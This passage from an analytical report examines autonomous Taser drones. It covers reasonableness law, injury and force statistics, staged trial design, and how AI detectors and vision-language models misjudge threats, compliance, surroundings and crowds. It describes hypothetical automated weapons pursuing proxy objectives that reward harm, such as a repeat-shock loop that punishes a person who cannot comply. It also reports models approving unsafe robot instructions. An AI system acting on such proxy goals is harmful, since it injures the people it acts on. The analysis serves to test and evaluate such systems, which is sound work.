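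Software could repeat the loop many times a second. This would be an advantage in ending force, because a system that detected that the knife had dropped could cut the current faster than any officer. But reassessment requires more than taking the same measurements again. The officers learned about the medication because someone thought to ask, and they changed their goal. A system with a fixed objective of stopping anyone who holds a blade could neither ask nor change its goal.

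### Which judgments a sensor can make

These rules require three kinds of judgment. Some concern facts that sensors can measure directly. Others involve using sensor data to infer something sensors can't detect, such as what a person intends. The rest are evaluations, in which somebody decides how much a fact matters.

| Judgment | Kind | What software could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person within the permitted range? | Measurement | A distance reading |
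| Which part of the body is the weapon aimed at? | Measurement | A camera estimate, which may be out of date if the person moves |
| How long has the current run, or how many rounds has the weapon fired? | Measurement | A clock and a counter |
| Did the system give a warning first? | Measurement | A log of the time and volume |
| Did the person hear and understand it? | Inference | Clues such as a turned head |
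| Can the person comply? | Inference | A map of exits, if it is current |
| Does the person intend to attack, flee or surrender? | Inference | A prediction from movement |
| Is this individual the threat, or just standing near it? | Inference | Tracking, if nobody blocks the view |
| Is the person ill, pregnant or otherwise vulnerable? | Inference | Visible signs only |
| Would force reduce the danger? | Inference | Statistics from earlier cases |
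| Is the danger immediate enough to act now? | Evaluation | Estimates of speed and distance |
| Is the offence serious enough? | Evaluation | A list of offences that people ranked in advance |
| Have the police tried enough alternatives? | Evaluation | A record of what they tried |
| Is the expected harm excessive? | Evaluation | An estimate of the harm |
| Is the force reasonable overall? | Evaluation | The relevant facts it has recorded |

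Some judgments are easy to put in the wrong group. Deciding whether someone is armed requires inference, though it sounds like a measurement. Software that labels an object as a knife, for example, infers this from the object's shape. Deciding whether a bread knife pointing at the floor counts as a weapon is also partly an evaluation.

The groups also differ in how well anyone can test them. Engineers can check a rangefinder against a tape measure, but they can test an inference only if somebody later establishes the truth, and nobody may ever know whether Bryan heard the order. Evaluations have no independent answer to check against. Training software on court rulings would not supply one, because few uses of force reach a judge, and the judges disagree. Attempts to calculate proportionality have the same problem.

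A department can replace an evaluation with a measurement by setting a numerical limit, such as no Taser shots at anyone standing still more than 15 feet away. This can be a good idea, and that limit would have protected Bryan. But the people who chose the limit would have judged what is reasonable without seeing the person, and the software would only apply their decision. Measurements can be used to rule out shots that would break such a rule, but they can't show that the remaining shots are justified.

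### When no officer makes the decision

Under *Graham*, a court compares what an officer did with what a reasonable officer would have done on the same facts. In *Barnes*, the Supreme Court described what the court reviews as "the officer's choice in that moment", but no officer makes that choice when an autonomous system fires.

One could reply that the test should suit a machine because it already ignores motives. A court could ask whether a reasonable officer in the same position would have fired, without examining the software's internal workings. This would work in easy cases like Bryan's, where the shock was unreasonable no matter who or what delivered it.

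The reasonableness standard works much less well when the system gets the facts wrong. Suppose an autonomous drone shocks a man because its software classified his phone as a knife. Courts judge officers on the facts known to them at the time and forgive reasonable mistakes. With a human officer, jurors can imagine the light, the distance and the moving hand, and ask whether they might have made the same mistake. They can't do this with an image classifier, which may usually recognise knives better than people do but still misread an image that would fool nobody. Its error rate in testing would help show whether the police should have bought it, but not whether this particular mistake was reasonable.

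No one else's point of view fits either. The engineer who set the threshold knew nothing about the man with the phone. A supervisor with a stop button may have seen him for one second and chose not to interfere, which is different from choosing to shoot. The police chief who approved the system was deciding about thousands of future encounters. A court could review any of these choices, but they differ from the kind of choice *Graham* was written for, and it is a further question who should be liable for them.

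The test also gives officers some leeway because they often have to make split-second judgments in tense and uncertain conditions. A drone feels no fear and has no life to lose. If courts gave it the same leeway, police departments would benefit from an allowance for human limits even when no human made the decision. Withholding the leeway seems fairer, but judges would then need a new standard, because they would no longer be comparing the drone with a reasonable officer.

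An officer can at least answer questions. MacPherson had to testify about the step he said Bryan took, and the judges could compare his account with the blood on the road. A machine's log might show a threat score of 0.87 and a firing threshold of 0.85. A reviewer could tell from these numbers why the weapon fired, but would still need a justification for the 0.85 threshold.

Finally, what a reasonable officer knows changes with the law. Both MacPherson and the officers who shocked Armstrong received qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages if the law was unclear when they acted. According to the ABA Journal, the Fourth Circuit judges added that officers "should now be on notice". Police learn about such rulings through training, imperfectly and at different speeds. A drone's firing rule doesn't change until somebody reads the ruling, translates it into code and updates every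 machine.

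## Estimating the harm an automated system would do

Even a system updated to follow every court ruling would injure some of the people it fired at, and a buyer needs to estimate how many. Injury rates from police records depend on officers' choices about whom to use force on, how much to use, and when to stop. An autonomous system would make these choices differently. Because of this transfer problem, a buyer can't estimate injuries by multiplying a police injury rate by the expected number of uses.

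An officer who sees that a man is frail, or is standing at the top of a staircase, may decide not to fire. The injury records therefore include few such people, which makes the Taser look safer than it would be if officers missed these risks. Software that misses them would shock people whom officers would have spared. A drone may also give longer shocks than an officer would, while police are on their way.

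Correcting the old rates for these differences would require knowing when officers were supposed to hold back. Nielsen and colleagues found that none of the 19 articles in their review clearly described the laws and tactical guidelines the officers were following. Without this information, nobody can work out how much of a low injury rate came from the weapon and how much from the officers' restraint.

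### How a lower injury rate can mean more injuries

The number of people injured is the product of three figures: the number of encounters, the share in which someone uses force, and the share of those uses that cause an injury. Suppose officers have 10,000 encounters a year, use force in 2% of them and injure 25% of the people they use it on. That makes 200 uses and 50 injured people. Suppose an automated system then handles the same number of encounters and injures only 15% of the people it uses force on, but uses force in 5% of encounters. That makes 500 uses and 75 injured people. The supplier can truthfully advertise a 40% lower injury rate per use of force, although the number of injured people has risen by half.

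To injure fewer people than the officers did, this system would have to use force in less than 3.3% of encounters (50 injuries divided by 15% is 333 uses).

The lower rate may not even mean that the system is gentler. Suppose it treats the original 200 people as the officers did and injures 50 of them. It also uses force on 300 people whom officers would only have talked to, and because these people resist less, it injures only 25 of them. The overall rate is again 75 out of 500, or 15%, but the original 200 are no safer and 25 more people are injured.

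These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A study funded by the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, found that the share of force incidents that injured a civilian ranged from 17% to 64% across police departments. A real comparison should also include injured officers and bystanders, and count serious injuries separately.

A loose definition of "use" can hide a further increase in harm. Northamptonshire Police's *Taser Framework* (2026) lists 794 incidents of Taser use in the English county over 12 months, but only 53 firings. Officers mostly only drew the weapon, aimed it or put its red dot on someone. If a developer trained software to fire whenever officers had "used" a Taser, the county could have 15 times as many firings.

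### Whether carrying a Taser leads to more force

The closest evidence on frequency comes from police forces that gave Tasers to officers who had not carried them before. *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"* (Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, 2019) reported a randomised trial with the City of London Police, who cover the capital's financial district. Between June 2016 and June 2017, 400 shifts included an officer with a Taser and 400 did not. Officers dealt with 5,981 incidents across the two groups.

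Officers with a Taser used force 48% more often than officers on the shifts without one. Their unarmed colleagues on the same shifts used force 19% more often, and the increase across the whole police force was 23%. The trial counted handcuffing and physical restraint as force, and almost none of the force used was Taser fire. According to the University of Cambridge, where Ariel works, officers drew a Taser only nine times and fired it twice.

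The researchers attribute the increase to a "weapons effect", in which the sight of a weapon makes some suspects more aggressive and officers then respond with more force. They suggest hiding the Taser. In support, they point out that assaults on officers doubled, from three to six, while complaints fell from nine to five and injuries to suspects did not rise. But if Tasers made no difference, nine assaults would still split at least that unevenly about half the time. The officers also knew which shifts had a Taser, and some may have intervened in situations they would otherwise have left alone.

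In *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*, the Police Federation of England and Wales, which represents rank-and-file officers, disputed the findings. Its vice chair said the study provided "a catchy headline" but that its details raised serious concerns. Because the study used random assignment, it is still the best evidence that merely having a Taser available can increase force, at least in one small and unusual district. A drone hovering at head height could have a stronger effect than a holstered Taser, though one shut in a box on the ceiling might not provoke anyone.

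Chicago's experience covers a longer period. In March 2010 its police department began issuing Tasers to patrol officers, when previously only sergeants and field training officers had carried them. Ba and Grogger (2018), in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, compared how the two groups' use of force changed. The monthly averages for patrol officers were:

| Per month | 2005 to February 2010 | March 2010 to August 2012 | September 2012 to 2015 |
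|---|---|---|---|
| Taser incidents per 100 officers | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| All force incidents per 100 officers | 2.59 | 3.12 | 2.63 |
| Share of incidents that injured a civilian | 26% | 25% | 25% |
| Incidents that injured a civilian, per 100 officers | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

In the first period with Tasers, the injury rate fell slightly and the number of injuries rose by 15%, much as in the invented example. Some of this increase would probably have happened anyway, because sergeants were also using more force. After allowing for that, Ba and Grogger estimated that the policy had raised total force by just over 10%, though this estimate was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. They found no clear effect on the number of injured civilians. They also estimated that roughly half of the extra Taser incidents replaced another kind of force and the rest were additional.

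In late 2012 the department bought a new model and retrained its officers on health risks and their personal liability. The estimated effect then reversed, with Tasers reducing patrol officers' total use of force by about 14%. Fewer officers got hurt, but the number of injured civilians still showed no clear change. The training may well have made the difference, but the new model arrived at the same time, so the study can't separate their effects. The injury figures come from officers' own reports and don't show severity.

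Ba and Grogger mention a much larger increase at the Washington State Patrol, from 269 force incidents in the year before it adopted Tasers to 469 in the year after. That comparison has no control group, so a rise in crime could explain the increase just as well.

### Injuries and deaths after agencies adopted Tasers

Most before-and-after studies found fewer injuries once officers had Tasers. In three of the four that Nielsen and colleagues reviewed, the risk of injury to civilians was 30 to 78% lower. The National Institute of Justice reports that the injury rate for suspects fell by more than half in Orlando, Florida, and by 30% in Austin, Texas.

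These figures are mostly injury rates per use of force, so they don't reflect changes in how often force is used. After Tasers arrived, force incidents became less common in Austin, so the number of injured suspects must have fallen along with the rate. Incidents became more common in Orlando, where the number fell only if the drop in the rate outweighed the rise in incidents.

*Comparing safety outcomes in police use-of-force cases for law enforcement agencies* (Taylor, Woods and colleagues, 2009) used a stronger design, matching seven agencies that adopted Tasers with six that did not. In the agencies with Tasers, a suspect's odds of injury and of severe injury in a force incident were each more than 40% lower. The researchers found no effect on deaths, but their data included only 44. The share of force incidents in which the suspect died rose from 0.2% to 0.4% in the agencies that adopted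 Tasers and stayed at 0.9% in the others. That rise could reflect either a real doubling of the risk or chance.

The study with the alarming result divided deaths by arrests, so its figures would reflect any change in how often officers used force. Lee, Vittinghoff and colleagues (2009), in *Relation of Taser (Electrical Stun Gun) Deployment*, surveyed police and sheriff's departments in California. Fifty supplied figures on sudden deaths in custody without lethal force, and 21 supplied figures on deaths from police gunfire:

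| Period | Sudden deaths per 100,000 arrests | Gunfire deaths per 100,000 arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Five years before Tasers | 0.93 | 6.66 |
| Year of adoption | 0.61 | 14.1 |
| First full year | 5.96 | 15.1 |
| Second to fifth years | 1.44 | 9.1 |

Sudden deaths were 6.4 times as common in the first full year after departments adopted Tasers as before (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 12.8). Lee and colleagues did not ask whether officers had used a Taser on the people who died, so the increase can't be attributed to the shocks themselves. They suspect that officers used the new weapon too freely at first and that some confrontations escalated until someone fired a gun. A statewide crime wave is an unlikely explanation, because the departments adopted Tasers in different years. Better record-keeping after adoption is harder to rule out, and so is selective reporting. However, the researchers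 thought that departments with well-publicised deaths were the least likely to reply, which would hide part of any increase.

In the year departments adopted Tasers, when they had them for only some of the months, the sudden-death rate was slightly lower than before. An evaluation that stopped at the end of that year would have missed the later increase, and a short pilot of an automated system could miss one in the same way.

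### Evidence that Tasers replace worse force

An extra Taser shock may save a life if the officer would otherwise have used a gun. UC Merced's *Judicial Decisions on Electronic Control Devices and Police Escalation of Force* (2024) summarises a study by the political scientists Courtenay Monroe, Sophia Hatz and Kristine Eck, who followed changes in how strictly US appeals courts treated Tasers. They found that a switch in strictness was associated with an increase in the number of people police shot dead. If stricter rulings caused the increase, rulings like those in Bryan's and Armstrong's cases may have led to deaths that the judges could not see. But there are only about a dozen of these regional courts, so a few unusual years could affect the result.

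Ba and Grogger describe a training experiment with 64 officers, half of whom carried Tasers as well as their usual weapons. Faced with potentially lethal resistance, 17 of the 32 officers without Tasers turned to their firearms, compared with 7 of the 32 with Tasers. In *Technological Innovation and Police Officers' Understanding and Use of Force*, Sierra-Arévalo reports that officers also credited the Taser with sparing people they could lawfully have shot, especially mentally ill people. The same officers linked the Taser's reputation for safety to excessive use by young, inexperienced colleagues.

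Real shootings provide less support. Chicago recorded 733 force incidents involving firearms over 11 years, many more than earlier studies had, and Ba and Grogger found no significant reduction in them from Tasers. In *Revenge Effects and Electronic Control Weapons*, Vaughn, Greene and Klinger (2023) found numerous cases in which having a Taser present led officers to shoot someone they otherwise would not have shot. This could happen, for example, if an officer moved close enough to use the Taser, it failed, and the person could now reach the officer.

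Tasers probably replace guns in some encounters, but too rarely to show up in Chicago's figures. A supplier who says a drone will replace guns should therefore have to say in which encounters. A department can check that claim by counting its armed standoffs. If it had six last year and expects to fly the drone 200 times, most flights will replace something milder than a gun.

### What distance might change

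The officers in these studies usually had to be close enough to the person to get hurt, so the results don't show how an operator in another building would behave. Ba and Grogger's model of how officers choose between kinds of force gives some idea of this. In the model, an officer compares the time each option takes, the risk of injury to both sides and the risk of punishment for excessive force, then picks the option with the lowest expected loss.

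Distance removes the risk to the operator, and with it the main reason to choose a gun. It also makes talking safer, but talking still takes longer than a five-second shock. If operators feel less concern for someone they see on a screen, as Axon's former advisers feared, they would also give less weight to the injury. So the model predicts fewer shootings but perhaps more shocks in cases where an officer on the spot would have kept talking.

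An autonomous system bears none of these burdens. Its threshold and its errors determine how often it fires, so engineers can estimate that frequency before anyone connects a weapon.

### What an absence of injuries can show

Injuries are much harder to estimate in advance, and a supplier may offer a short record with no serious injuries as proof of safety. Suppose every use has the same chance *p* of causing a serious injury, and that the uses are independent of one another. The chance that *n* uses cause none is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5% and treat anything higher as ruled out:

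*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large numbers, the answer is close to 3 divided by *n*.

None of the 14 volunteers who took long shocks from a TASER 10 had a serious injury. With *n* = 14, the formula gives about 19%. If the weapon seriously injured almost one person in five, an experiment of that size would still have a 5% chance of finding no injuries at all. Larger numbers narrow the range slowly:

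| Uses without a serious injury | Highest rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19%, or about 1 in 5 |
| 100 | 3%, or about 1 in 34 |
| 300 | 1%, or about 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or about 1 in 330 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or about 1 in 1,000 |

To show that the rate of serious injury is below 1 in 1,000 uses, a supplier needs about 3,000 consecutive uses without one. At 53 firings a year, Northamptonshire Police would take about 57 years to reach that number. A single serious injury raises the requirement to about 4,700 uses.

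Even a good system will often fail this test, so failing doesn't prove that a system is dangerous. If a system's true rate were 1 serious injury in 2,000 uses, half the permitted maximum, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 uses without one.

A system that passes could still be unsafe for some groups, because the formula assumes that everyone faces the same risk. Only nine of Northamptonshire's 794 uses involved someone aged 65 or over. At that proportion, 3,000 uses would include about 34 older people. If none of them were seriously hurt, their true rate of serious injury could still be as high as 8%. Older people are also among those most likely to be badly hurt in a fall.

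### A trial in three stages

A buyer can still learn a good deal before the system fires at anyone, first by running the software on recordings of past encounters and logging what it would have done. The recordings must include encounters that ended without force. In the earlier example, officers used no force in 9,800 of their 10,000 encounters. A system that wrongly fired in 3% of those 9,800 would add 294 uses of force, and a test on only the other 200 encounters would miss all 294.

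Replaying recorded encounters through the software harms nobody, and developers can repeat it for each new version. But the people in a recording can't react to the software. If it would have shouted a warning where the officer stayed quiet, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. The camera angle may also be wrong, since an officer's body camera doesn't show what a drone near the ceiling would see. Developers can therefore use replay to identify a bad system, but not to establish that a system is safe.

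In the second stage, the software runs while officers handle real encounters, with no weapon connected and its decisions hidden from everyone present. This gives a much better estimate of how often it would fire. If it would have fired in 5% of 10,000 encounters, the estimate would be accurate to within about half a percentage point for similar encounters. Reviewers should look first at the cases in which the software would have fired but the officers resolved the encounter without force. In most of these, it would probably have shocked someone unnecessarily. Cases in which only the officers used force are harder to interpret because nobody knows what would have happened if they had waited.

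Silent running can't show how people would react to an armed drone or how badly it would hurt them, but it may still give the buyer enough information to decide. If the system in the example would have fired in 5% of encounters, well above its 3.3% break-even point, the buyer can reject it without anyone getting hurt.

Only the third stage involves real force, and the people it is used on will not have volunteered. The department should therefore limit it to a narrow set of situations, have an officer approve each shot, and decide in advance how many serious injuries would end the trial. Researchers could follow the London study by assigning shifts at random to have the system or not, then comparing all the injuries on the two sets of shifts. Unlike an injury rate per use, this comparison includes the effect of using force more often. Given the Californian deaths, the trial should continue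 well beyond the first full year. Its evaluators should have no ties to the supplier, since Azadani and colleagues found that such ties were associated with favourable conclusions about Tasers.

A trial as large as London's could detect a change in how often officers use force, but it would provide almost no information about rare injuries. Two firings without a serious injury are compatible with a true injury rate of up to 78%. The trial would also test the system only with an officer approving each shot. Without that officer, the system would fire at people the officer would have chosen not to shoot, so its earlier record would no longer apply. The same problem arises when an update changes the firing rule, so a supplier can't reach 3,000 uses by combining versions with different rules.

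Results from one department may not hold in another. *Police Use of TASER*, in *Police Quarterly*, notes that almost all Taser research covers a single police force. AIR (2025), a US research organisation, pooled studies of reforms meant to reduce police force and estimated an average fall of 11% in incidents, which was not statistically significant. The likely result of a new study of such a reform ranged from a 35% fall to an increase. Before buying a system that succeeded in a trial elsewhere, a department should at least repeat the silent stage with its own officers.

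## Finding how automated decisions go wrong

A silent trial produces a log of what the software would have done, and reviewers need to know which mistakes to look for in it. No autonomous less-lethal weapon is known to be in service, so the evidence about likely mistakes comes from systems that do part of the job. These are mainly gun detectors in schools, and language and vision models that researchers have tested on judging emergencies, police calls or robot actions.

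### Mistaken threats

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was eating crisps with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert's gun detector, which scans footage from the school's cameras, flagged Allen as possibly armed. Eight police officers arrived, several with guns drawn, and made all four boys kneel while they handcuffed and searched them. They found no weapon. This account comes from the boys' legal complaint, as reported by Simpson (2026) in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*.

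Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that, according to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a firearm at 90%. Maryland's inspector general for education found that the software had responded to the position and angle of Allen's hand and to the reflective object in it, which stuck out slightly beyond the fingers, and had not simply mistaken the bag for a gun.

In the timeline published by Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 three officials had looked at the images and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, and the first patrol car arrived at 7:23. According to The Banner, the inspector general found that users could miss the cancellation message if they enlarged the picture on a phone. A weapon triggered by the detector's score would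 have fired at 7:04, before any of the three officials had seen the images.

People did better than the software here, but not reliably. Omnilert's monitoring staff had reviewed the alert and passed it on. The officers at the scene decided the picture looked more like a bag, according to the local television station WMAR, but by then they had searched Allen and knew what it showed.

Within weeks, the same system brought police to another Baltimore County school, Parkville High, where they again found no weapon (Hoodline, 2025). In December 2025 a detector from a different company, ZeroEyes, put a Florida middle school into lockdown over a clarinet. The pupil was dressed as a soldier for a Christmas costume day, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). He was holding the clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle", according to a police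 report quoted in News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025). ZeroEyes employees had checked that alert too, and a co-founder denied that it was an error.

The clarinet looked like a gun partly because of what surrounded it. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) examines a similar fault in models that take both images and text and are used to look for hazards on construction sites. These vision-language models raise false alarms because certain objects usually appear together in dangerous scenes, even when the objects' positions show no danger. Camouflage and a raised elbow may have misled ZeroEyes's software in the same way in Florida, though only an analysis of the software could confirm it.

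Testers can look for this fault by changing one feature at a time. They might film the same pupil with the clarinet at his side, then in the same posture with empty hands, then in ordinary clothes. If the alarm stops when only the clothes change, the software relies on the clothes.

A different kind of sensor doesn't necessarily help. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes a system that is meant to detect concealed weapons by their effect on Wi-Fi signals. It had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but its superintendent said the result was "not near" that. The company replied that the school was a test site and that it was not yet supporting operational use.

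### Why an accurate detector still raises mostly false alarms

Even 95% accuracy would have been a poor result if it meant that one unarmed pupil in 20 set off the alarm. A school with 1,700 pupils would then have 85 false alarms every morning.

Even a much better detector can raise false alarms often. Suppose each of the 1,700 pupils passes a camera 20 times a day for 180 school days, which makes 6.12 million passages a year. At one false alarm per 100,000 passages, the school would have about 61 a year, or one every three school days. A hypothetical weapon that fired automatically on every alarm would fire that often by mistake, whereas the school detectors described here send an alert to people.

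Suppose someone carries a visible gun past the cameras once in ten years, and the detector never misses one. Over those ten years it would raise one true alarm and 612 false ones, so only about 0.16% of its alarms would be real. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect. When what a test detects is rare enough, nearly all its positive results are wrong, even if the test is accurate.

The pattern was similar in Baltimore County, where Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, Matthews reports. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools over two years required notifying the police. If both percentages cover the same flags, fewer than one in 2,500 flags required police notification. Not all the others were errors, since some showed replica weapons or objects worth a second look, but a weapon triggered by the software's first flag would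 have fired at the people involved in those cases too.

Raising the score needed for an alarm would reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more guns. Omnilert's system was running at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 when a pupil shot a classmate dead. The Washington Post, citing CNN, reported that the system failed to detect the handgun because the gunman was too far from the cameras. A supplier should give both error rates at the same setting, so that it cannot quote the false alarms from a strict setting and the missed guns from a loose one.

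The school in the example would need a rate of one false alarm in 6.12 million passages to have only one a year. By the earlier rule of dividing 3 by the number of trials, showing that the rate was no higher would take about 18 million passages without a false alarm, or three years at that school. The rule also assumes that errors are independent, which they probably aren't, because the same pupil carries the same clarinet past the same camera every day. Testers should therefore count false alarms by camera, hour and object as well as in total.

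### The right object with the wrong meaning

Software can identify an object correctly and still misjudge the scene. Colledanchise (2021), in *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, imagines people playing airsoft, a game with replica guns that fire plastic pellets, in an abandoned building. A bystander reports trespassers, and the police send in a reconnaissance drone. It detects a woman shooting a rifle at a man and fires its Taser at her.

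The drone correctly detected the rifle shape, the aim and the shot. It had no information that this was a game, and a better camera wouldn't have provided it. People make this mistake too. Colledanchise mentions three Swedish officers who shot dead a disabled man carrying a toy gun, and an American officer who opened fire on a man with autism, believing the man was holding his therapist hostage.

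Researchers test whether models misjudge danger by pairing scenes that look alike but differ in meaning. *Better Safe Than Sorry?* (Choi, Lee and Song, 2025) matched 100 pictures of emergencies with 100 similar pictures of safe situations. The conference version covers 17 vision-language models and reports an "overreaction problem", in which the models tended to treat the safe pictures as emergencies.

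*GuardianBench* (2026) found the opposite tendency with a different question. Each pair of test cases used the same scene but gave a robot a safe instruction in one case and an unsafe instruction in the other. Across 13 models and 1,512 pairs, the models judged 88.1% of the safe instructions correctly but only 30.1% of the unsafe ones. They got both halves of a pair right 24.1% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. In most of the failures, the model approved both instructions. A smaller test with real photographs gave a similar ranking of the models.

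The two results are compatible, since a model may classify too many pictures as emergencies and also too many proposed actions as safe. Both errors would make an armed system more likely to fire. The models in these studies are no longer the newest, so a buyer should run paired tests on the model being offered instead of relying on the published percentages.

A model's answers may also contradict each other. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024) tested three earlier models on home-security videos, asking whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether someone should call the police. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reproduces an example in which GPT-4 found no crime but recommended calling the police. Human annotators described the person in the video as a visitor waiting at the door. If the log records the threat finding and the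 chosen action separately, reviewers can easily find this fault by searching for cases where the system chose force without finding a threat.

Some tests would miss all of these faults. *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (2026) tested three models on 75 questions and compared their answers with reference answers from Korean police manuals. That is a reasonable way to check whether a model knows police procedure, but the airsoft drone could pass such a test and still shock the woman.

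### Descriptions that change the answer

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, wrote 15 emergency calls in two versions each. For religion and race, one version mentioned that someone wore Muslim dress, had a Muslim name or was a Black man, and the other left this out. For gender, one version had a man where the other had a woman. Eleven models assigned each version one of five priority levels, 30 times in English and 30 times in Chinese, for a total of 19,800 classifications.

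When the call described violence already under way, the change in description moved the priority by an average of 0.015 levels. In the nine more ambiguous calls, such as one about a man loitering near a monument, the average shift was 0.207 levels. All 34 shifts of half a level or more came from ambiguous calls.

The shifts also went in different directions. Describing a man as Muslim raised the average priority when he left a bag in an underground station and lowered it when he loitered near the monument. Describing a man as Black lowered the priority in English when he followed someone home. A developer therefore can't correct the bias by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, and an average over all calls could hide it.

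People also have more trouble with ambiguous calls. Guey and colleagues cite an analysis of 515,155 police calls in which dispatchers correctly classified 93% of calls about incidents in progress and 83% of the rest. The model study measured how much a description changed the answer, not how often the answer was right, so these figures can't show whether people or models are better at the job.

Asking a model to explain its decisions is a weak safeguard. In an example from *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025), a model labelled an African man "Criminal", and its explanation for the label wrongly described his photograph as a "mugshot".

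The inspector general concluded that Omnilert had shown no bias at Kenwood, because its software does not consider a person's race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part, The Banner reports. A detector that ignores race could still make more mistakes about dark hands in poor light. To find out, someone would have to compare false-alarm rates between groups.

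### Misread compliance and the repeat-shock loop

A person can obey an order only if they perceive it, understand it and are physically able to carry it out. The system must then recognise that they have done so. A deaf woman may not hear the order, a man in a psychotic crisis may hear it but not understand it, and someone with a paralysed arm can't raise both hands. A simple log would record all three as "order given, no compliance".

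Recognition may be worse for some of the same people. *VIGNETTE* (2025) asked three small vision-language models who was in a picture and what they were doing. The models were much more accurate about people described as athletic or healthy than about some disabled people. They also did badly with people who wore glasses or were clean-shaven, so disability can't be the whole explanation.

Fear can also look like defiance. According to the complaint Simpson describes, one officer at Kenwood told the boys, "Hey, thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem." A frightened 16-year-old who ran from eight armed officers would have seemed to confirm the false alarm.

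The worst case is a rule to repeat the shock until the person complies, because the shock itself can prevent compliance. Suppose a drone shocks a man who is holding a knife:

1. The current runs for five seconds. The muscles of his hand contract, and his fingers stay closed around the handle.
2. The current stops. The software waits two seconds and then checks whether he has dropped the knife.
3. He needs four seconds to regain control of his fingers, so he is still holding it.
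4. The software records a refusal and shocks him again.

With these invented times, he can never comply. In the first minute he would receive nine shocks and 44 seconds of current, far more than nearly all the volunteers in the experiments received. If the probes landed too close together to lock his muscles, he might instead thrash in pain, and the software could classify that as resistance.

This loop is a prediction based on how Tasers work, and no known machine has done it. It would be hard to spot by reviewing one decision at a time, because the man was holding a knife at every check. Reviewers could recognize it by looking in the log for a series of shocks, all given for the same reason and separated by exactly the waiting time.

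Engineers can test for the loop without hurting anyone by using a dummy whose hand opens only after a set delay. They would vary the delay from one to ten seconds and check whether the weapon ever fires again before the hand could have opened. They can also disconnect the weapon, ask deaf people, wheelchair users and people who don't speak the local language to respond to the system's orders, and count how many the system labels as refusing.

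Officers also shock people repeatedly, but an officer who hears someone say "I can't let go" can work out what is happening. The drone's rule uses only the position of the knife.

### Objectives that reward the wrong result

Software needs a goal it can measure, and that goal may differ from what the police want. If the goal is to stop a person moving, a man who has calmed down and a man who has stopped breathing get the same score, and someone who obeys an order to crawl away from the drone counts as a failure.

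Clearing an area is an equally risky goal. The software could measure success by how many people remain and how quickly the rest leave. That measure would reward a fast escape, even one that ends in a crush like those described earlier. It would also count people pushed into a stairwell out of the camera's view the same as people who went home.

A system given a new job can also keep an objective that suited its old one. ZeroEyes's co-founder told The Washington Post that school and police officials want an alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt". This can be sensible when an alert only sends someone to look. If designers treat a missed gun as 99 times as bad as a needless alert, the software should raise an alert whenever the probability of a gun is above 1%. A weapon connected to the same threshold would fire at people who were nearly 99% likely to be unarmed. The alert threshold doesn't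 account for the harms of firing, and how to weigh those harms is a question of proportionality.

To find a bad objective, reviewers can take the encounters the system scored highest and check what happened to the people in them. If some went to hospital, the score leaves out something that matters. Developers can also make a simulated person faint halfway through an encounter and see whether the score goes up.

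### Unsafe surroundings

A system may judge the person correctly but overlook the staircase behind them. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tested whether models could recognise unsafe actions by household robots. For the mildest hazards, the rate of overlooking something relevant in the scene was 48.0% for GPT-5.1 and 65.5% for Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model. Potentially fatal hazards were easier to see, but with these Qwen3 more often failed to work out what would happen next (17.2%).

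The researchers' own system, which separates seeing from reasoning, eliminated the second kind of error and nearly eliminated the first for all but the mildest hazards. The problem may therefore be solvable in homes, but a weapon creates hazards that a household test doesn't cover. Software trained to recognise ordinary dangers could correctly label the top of a staircase as safe for a man standing still, then a second later fire a Taser that locks his legs and makes the same spot deadly.

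Detecting danger also doesn't guarantee a safe response. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) showed 1,506 videos of developing accidents to three models that turn camera images into robot movements. Activity inside the models changed as the harm approached, although about two-thirds of the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for ordinary changes in the picture. Yet the first movement was mostly towards the danger for all three models on the larger set of videos and for two on the smaller one. A supplier's evidence that its model detects danger internally is therefore not enough, and a buyer should also ask what the machine does in response.

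A simple test is to have the same actor make the same movements on a carpet, at the top of a staircase and beside a road. If the decision to fire never changes, the software probably isn't taking the surroundings into account.

### A crowd treated as one target

At Kenwood the detector flagged one boy and the officers handcuffed four. An automated system could do the same every time if it scored the threat from a group or an area instead of from each person. Suppose one person in a group of 20 throws a bottle and the system fires at the group. If each person is equally likely to be hit, on average 95% of the hits will be on people who threw nothing.

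Software that tracks individuals may lose track of two people when they pass behind a pillar or struggle over a knife, then swap their labels when they reappear. After that, everything the log records about the "armed" person describes the wrong person.

Testers can check whether the system mixes people up by having actors in similar clothes repeatedly cross in front of each other and counting how often a label moves from one actor to another. In real encounters, reviewers should be able to trace each intended shot to something the targeted person did. If the log contains only a score for the crowd, they can't, and that is reason enough to reject the system.

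### Provocation and spoofing

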